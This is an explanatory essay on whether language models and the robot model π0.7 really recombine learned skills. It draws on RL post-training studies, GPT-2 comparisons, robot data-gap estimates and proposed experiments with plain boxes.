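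*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training small models to edit lists and other data structures. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 (counting from zero) of the list 1, 2, 3, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. The other group practised sequences of operations, such as making that insertion, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

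Models trained on single operations got better at those operations but hardly any better at sequences, while models trained on sequences improved at both. The difference was largest when the calculation split into branches that the model had to combine at the end. On longer problems of this kind, the models trained on single operations almost always failed, although they could do each operation nearly perfectly.

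*OMEGA* includes a similar result. Sun and colleagues trained a model on two mathematical skills separately, for instance finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and factoring polynomials, and then tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of polynomials. The model became much better at each skill but usually not at problems that needed both.

However, a little practice at combining skills can help a model combine them in new ways. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of them. The model could then handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate skills. Training it to predict the next token on the same data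 had none of these effects.

*Composition-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern with mathematics problems. A model with four billion parameters got 69.4% of three-part problems right when its training included problems made by joining two others, and 40.3% when it did not. For a model with 30 billion parameters, including the joined problems raised the figure from 58.5% to 78.4%.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can create this ability from nothing. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with up to five parts. But the same training brought no improvement when the model had seen no combined problems beforehand, even though it could solve each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. Neither experiment suggests that practising the parts alone is enough.

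### Composing or matching fragments

A sceptic can explain many of these results without assuming that language models have any general ability to compose. A model trained on a large share of the internet has seen a vast number of fragments and the common ways of joining them, so it will appear to compose whenever both are familiar. The transformer trained on invented facts could use a fact as a second step only after training on examples that used it that way, while a person who understood the fact could use it anywhere. The models trained on single list operations could not chain them, which suggests that they had not learned what the operations mean. In *Faith and Fate*, the correct answers came from the well-practised parts of the training data.

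Yet some results are hard to explain as matching. Replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California" changed its answer as expected if the state were a real intermediate step. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the researchers pretrained a transformer on an artificial language of rewriting rules, so they knew all of its pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model had rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than in training and to build solutions of a shape they had never practised, though some shapes stayed difficult.

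A more striking case comes from mathematics, where by July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that a set of polynomial formulas that passes a certain test from calculus can always be undone by another set of polynomials. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. No one had published a counterexample for the model to copy. The ingredients of a polynomial are familiar to any algebra student, but this arrangement of them was new. This one success does not show how the model found the counterexample or how often such attempts fail.

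On balance, the evidence favours the view that language models really do compose what they have learned, but unevenly. If a model can correctly join fragments as small as one step of algebra in an order that nobody has used before, then "matching fragments" describes composition rather than an alternative to it. Sceptics have a stronger case about reliability, since models combine skills best when they have practised combining them, can write down intermediate results and do not have too many steps to complete.

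Dziri and colleagues could count familiar fragments because they fine-tuned GPT-3 on data they made themselves. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat that count for the newest models, because their training text is secret.

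## How far the robot result resembles recombination in language models

Ai and colleagues think π0.7 combined what it knew about air fryers much as a language model that knows French and JSON can give a French translation in JSON.

French inside JSON probably appears many times in the web pages and code used to train language models, though, because many websites keep their menus and messages in JSON files, one for each language. So the combination is probably not new, and as with the DROID clip, the training data may have contained most of it already.

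Sergey Levine prefers a comparison with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. In the article that BusinessGhana republished, he recalls when researchers first encountered its story about unicorns in the Andes. "Where the heck did it learn about unicorns ..." he asks, calling it "such a weird combination".

A person, not GPT-2, came up with that combination. Seattle Review of Books' *AI is too good at writing* (2019) reprints the human-written prompt, in which a scientist finds a remote Andean valley where a herd of unicorns speaks perfect English. GPT-2 continued the story, and in the model's first sentence the scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their horn. The model did combine something, because it wrote about a mythical animal in the style of science news.

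This makes the story more like the coached air fryer run than Levine may have intended. In both cases, a person decided what to combine and the model produced the details. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company chose its published samples, including this story, by hand and usually needed a few tries to get a good one. About half the attempts were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do poorly on technical or obscure topics.

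### Words and movements

The shirt folding on the UR5e is probably the robot test most like writing French in JSON. The fold corresponds to the French text and the robot's body to the format. The robot's task was harder in one respect, because π0.7 had to grip the cloth differently to suit the UR5e's arms, which are longer and are mounted differently, whereas JSON's brackets and quotation marks are the same whatever text they enclose.

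A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, from a fixed list, so it can reuse one exactly, but a robot never repeats a movement exactly, and small differences can matter a lot. According to the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it (Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*).

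A mistake in one part of a robot task also does more damage to the other parts than it would in text. A clumsy French word leaves the JSON valid and the rest of the translation usable. If the robot grips the fryer's handle at the wrong angle, it can't open the basket to put the potato in.

### Who plans the steps

A current language model can write out the steps of a long request and then carry them out itself, but π0.7 could finish loading the fryer only with a coach or a high-level policy trained on coaching sessions.

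GPT-2 could not plan reliably either. Lee writes that techniques such as long-context reasoning and tool use came years after GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. So the need for a coach puts π0.7 behind today's language models, but not clearly behind GPT-2, the model in Levine's comparison. Planning may also be the easier gap to close, because language models have already done much of a coach's job for other robots.

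### Looking for copies

If a developer publishes a language model's training text, researchers can search it for exact copies of the model's output. OpenAI later released part of GPT-2's training text, along with about 250,000 samples from each version of the model, so outsiders could look for overlaps.

Robot recordings give a search much less to match than text does. Two recordings of an arm opening the same fryer will have different images and joint positions throughout, because the light changes and the arm takes a slightly different path. A search has to rely on labels or some measure of similarity, and someone has to decide how similar two recordings must be to count as a match. The Decoder and Physical Intelligence disagreed about this when they looked at the same DROID clip.

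Text searches have gaps too, but they can at least rule out exact copies before researchers argue about the rest.

### Mistakes over four steps

Loading the fryer takes four scored steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the robot completes all four about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). At 0.8 per step, it completes all four about 41% of the time. Ai and colleagues give a success range of 60–80% for unseen tasks. To finish a four-step task at that rate, a robot must get each step right about 88–95% of the time.

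Retries improve these odds if the robot can still recover. Suppose it gets one retry at each step. The table compares a kitchen where every failure can be reversed with one where a quarter of failures can't, for example because the potato has rolled behind the counter.

| Success per try | No retry | One retry, every failure reversible | One retry, a quarter of failures final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 99% | 94% |
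| 0.8 | 41% | 85% | 72% |

Even with unlimited retries, the less reliable robot would finish only about 78% of the time in the second kitchen, because some failures rule out another attempt. To retry, the robot also has to detect that it failed, and π0.7 partly depended on the coach or the high-level policy for that.

A language model can discard a bad draft without consequences. If it has a 41% chance of solving a four-step problem, at least one of four independent drafts will be correct about 88% of the time. The model still has to recognize the correct one, and models sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one when they check their work. A robot's failed attempt changes its surroundings, so somebody has to put the potato back before the robot can start again from the same position.

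Physical failures are also expensive. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, said that one failure can ruin parts or even the whole robot, as 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. At the same event, the chief scientist of Dyna Robotics argued that recordings of robots making mistakes and recovering are the key to reliability. His company's robot once folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours without human help. But it was repeating a single task, where the same few mistakes probably recur and the company can collect recoveries from each.

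### How much less data robots have

Goldberg puts the gap between text and robot data at 100,000 years. A person would need about that long to read and view the web material used to train recent vision-language models, while the largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 covered about one year. He took the 100,000-year figure from a 2024 post by Kevin Black, one of π0.7's developers. In January 2026, Goldberg still described a massive shortage of robot data in an interview published as Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

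Newer datasets are much larger. Generalist AI trained GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, on half a million hours (about 57 years) of real-world data. With that dataset, the gap is about 1,750-fold. But much of the data seems to show people at work, which is not the kind of recording Goldberg counted. Yao said in July that the gap was still more than 10,000-fold, whether measured in hours or tokens.

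The table puts several datasets on one scale. For text, it assumes a person who reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping.

| Data | Size | Years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training text | 40 gigabytes | About 50 |
| GPT-3's training text | 300 billion tokens | About 1,700 |
| Text and images behind recent vision-language models | Goldberg's figure | About 100,000 |
| Largest teleoperated robot dataset, August 2025 | Goldberg's figure | About 1 |
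| Package sorting by Ambi Robotics' machines | Goldberg's figure | 22 |
| Dyna Robotics' training data | 200,000 hours | 23 |
| GEN-1's training data | 500,000 hours | 57 |
| What Yao thinks general-purpose robots need | 100 million hours | About 11,400 |

On this scale, the largest collection of physical data is about the size of GPT-2's training text and a thirtieth the size of GPT-3's, so Levine's choice of GPT-2 fits quite well, at least for the field as a whole. Ai and colleagues do not say how many hours of data they used to train π0.7.

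Hours are a crude measure, however, because they don't account for variety. A few hours of reading can cover dozens of subjects, while 22 years of package sorting covers one kind of task. YouTube also has about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count, but recovering precise three-dimensional movements from it is extremely hard.

Both men have a commercial interest in the problem. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics and recommends collecting data from robots that already do useful work, as Ambi does. Yao runs a company that supplies robot data. These interests are a reason to be cautious about their proposed remedies and about the figure of 100 million hours, which is a guess about a kind of robot nobody has built. They give less reason to doubt that a large gap exists, since anyone can compare the sizes of the datasets.

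### Does capability grow faster than data?

Levine's claim that capabilities go up "more than linearly with the amount of data" can be put in terms of the formula

N(D) ∝ D^β

where D is the amount of training data and N is the number of tasks the model can do reliably. If every task needs its own recordings, β is 1. If the robot can combine any verb it knows with any object, doubling both the verbs and the objects takes about twice the data but gives four times as many pairs, so β is 2. Levine's claim is that β is greater than 1.

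Two of the experiments by Ai and colleagues vary the data, but neither measures β. The laundry study tested only a familiar task. The diversity study tested new tasks, but only with the full dataset and four-fifths of it, and two points are too few to test whether the trend is a straight line.

The diversity study is, if anything, evidence against a simple reading of Levine's claim. The paper reports no clear gap between the full model and the one trained without a random fifth of the data. If the two did about equally well, the last fifth added little when it resembled the rest. More varied data did help. Levine may mean this too, since another recording of a familiar chore adds no new parts to combine, but in that case "the amount of data" is the wrong quantity to measure.

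Results from elsewhere don't settle the question either. Li Yuan reports that GEN-1, once its data passed half a million hours, succeeded at several simple tasks 99% of the time on average, up from 64% for the previous model. Those figures cover a few chosen tasks and don't measure how many new ones the model could do. A success rate also can't grow faster than the data for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

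To test the claim, the company could train four versions of π0.7, on a random eighth, quarter and half of its data and on all of it, then test each on the same 500 new tasks. If the versions completed 16, 40, 100 and 250 tasks, each doubling of the data would multiply the number completed by 2.5, and β would be about 1.3. A second series of tests could keep the number of recordings fixed and change only how many different chores they show.

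The list should include plenty of one-step tasks. On a four-step task, raising the success rate per step from 0.8 to 0.95 doubles the chance of finishing, from 41% to 81%. On a plot of task success against the amount of data, that could look like a sudden gain in recombination when the robot had only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

### What π0.7 inherits from the web

π0.7 is built around a language model, Gemma 3, so it isn't separate from the kind of model it is being compared with. Physical Intelligence also kept web data in the later training, including plain text and questions about pictures, and the model that generates the subgoal images learned from web data too. So when π0.7 handles a new request, some of the recombination may be what language and image models already do.

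This almost certainly happens with requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", as it did when RT-2 moved the can to Taylor Swift's picture.

The shirt folding is less clear. π0.7 matched the human operators with an 80% success rate when it was given subgoal images, and Ai and colleagues credit the image generator with building "visual analogies between the source and target robots". The images showed what grips and folds might look like on the UR5e. The generator may therefore have partly adapted the fold to the new robot, leaving π0.7 to find movements that matched the images.

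The image generator cannot fully explain the air fryer result, because the coached robot also did well without generated images. The backbone could still have supplied the knowledge of what an air fryer is and where its handle would be, but the robot could not have learned the pulling motion from web training.

There is some evidence that robots can recombine movements without this inheritance. Generalist AI describes its models as trained "from the ground up on physical experience", and its GEN-1.5 model swept blocks with a banana. But GEN-1.5 learned from a huge amount of human activity, which may have included similar behavior, since people often improvise with tools.

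### An experiment with plain boxes

To separate the two kinds of recombination, researchers could build grey boxes that resemble no appliance on the web. Each box would open in one of four ways (sliding, swinging, lifting or twisting) and have one of three handles (a bar, a knob or a loop), which makes 12 combinations. The robot would train on eight combinations that together include every handle and every way of opening, then try the other four. Researchers would specify the motion in the instruction, such as "lift the box open", so the task would require no prior knowledge of the box.

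The researchers would score two things separately:

chance of opening = chance of reaching the handle × chance of opening the box from there

Web knowledge should help mostly with reaching the handle. Suppose the robot reaches the handle 90% of the time on both familiar and new boxes, then opens 80% of the familiar boxes it reaches but only 40% of the new ones. Its overall success would fall from 72% on familiar boxes to 36% on new ones, and the whole drop would come from the opening movement. If it also opened 80% of the new boxes it reached, that would be good evidence that it could recombine movements.

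They could then repeat the test with no subgoal images, with images from the web-trained generator, and with images from a copy of the generator trained only on robot recordings. The difference in results between the two generators would show how much web training contributed through the images.

The same method would work badly for the backbone. The RT-2 tests showed that a large network without web training does badly with almost anything unfamiliar, so its failures would be weak evidence about recombination in particular. The plain boxes partly avoid this problem by making web knowledge less useful.

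### GPT-2, GPT-3 or something weaker

People in robotics disagree about which language model their field has caught up with. Lee dates the field's "GPT-3 moment" to RT-2 in 2023. Li Yuan reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, said GEN-1.5 reminded him of first using GPT-3. The speakers at the Shanghai forum expected a "ChatGPT moment" in two to five years. The Physical Intelligence researcher among them said four to five, and added that he would have said ten before he joined the company, according to 董.

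Generalist AI's account of GPT-3 is a more useful standard than the nickname. Earlier language models could occasionally do new tasks from a few examples, but GPT-3 could do so across a broad range of tasks, with average accuracy of about 45% after one example and up to 65% after about 100.

By that standard, π0.7 is closer to the flashes. It did a few short tasks without help, and longer ones with a person coaching it. Ashwin Balakrishna, one of its developers, told TechCrunch that he had bought a gear set at random and asked the robot to rotate a gear, and "it just worked". This is a better parallel to language models than the air fryer because nobody broke the task into steps, but it is only one anecdote about a short movement.

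GPT-2 had evidence of breadth that π0.7 lacks. Without training for the test, it raised the best score on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, from 63.7% to 70.7%, and it set records on several other public tests. The π0.7 team acknowledged to TechCrunch that robotics has no real equivalent of such standard tests. π0.7 may be at least as reliable as GPT-2, though writing a story and doing a kitchen chore are hard to compare. π0.7 had a 60–80% success rate on unseen tasks, while GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics.

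The practical difference from GPT-3 is larger. People could give GPT-3 a new task by writing a prompt, while outside developers using Physical Intelligence's service still start by uploading data and fine-tuning a model.

The comparison with GPT-2 is therefore reasonable for the short tasks and somewhat generous for the air fryer, where a person supplied the order of the steps. It does not imply that a robot equivalent of GPT-3 is about a year away, even though GPT-3 came about a year after GPT-2. OpenAI could train on far more text because people had already written it and put it on the web, while most of the robot data that Yao and Goldberg want does not exist yet.
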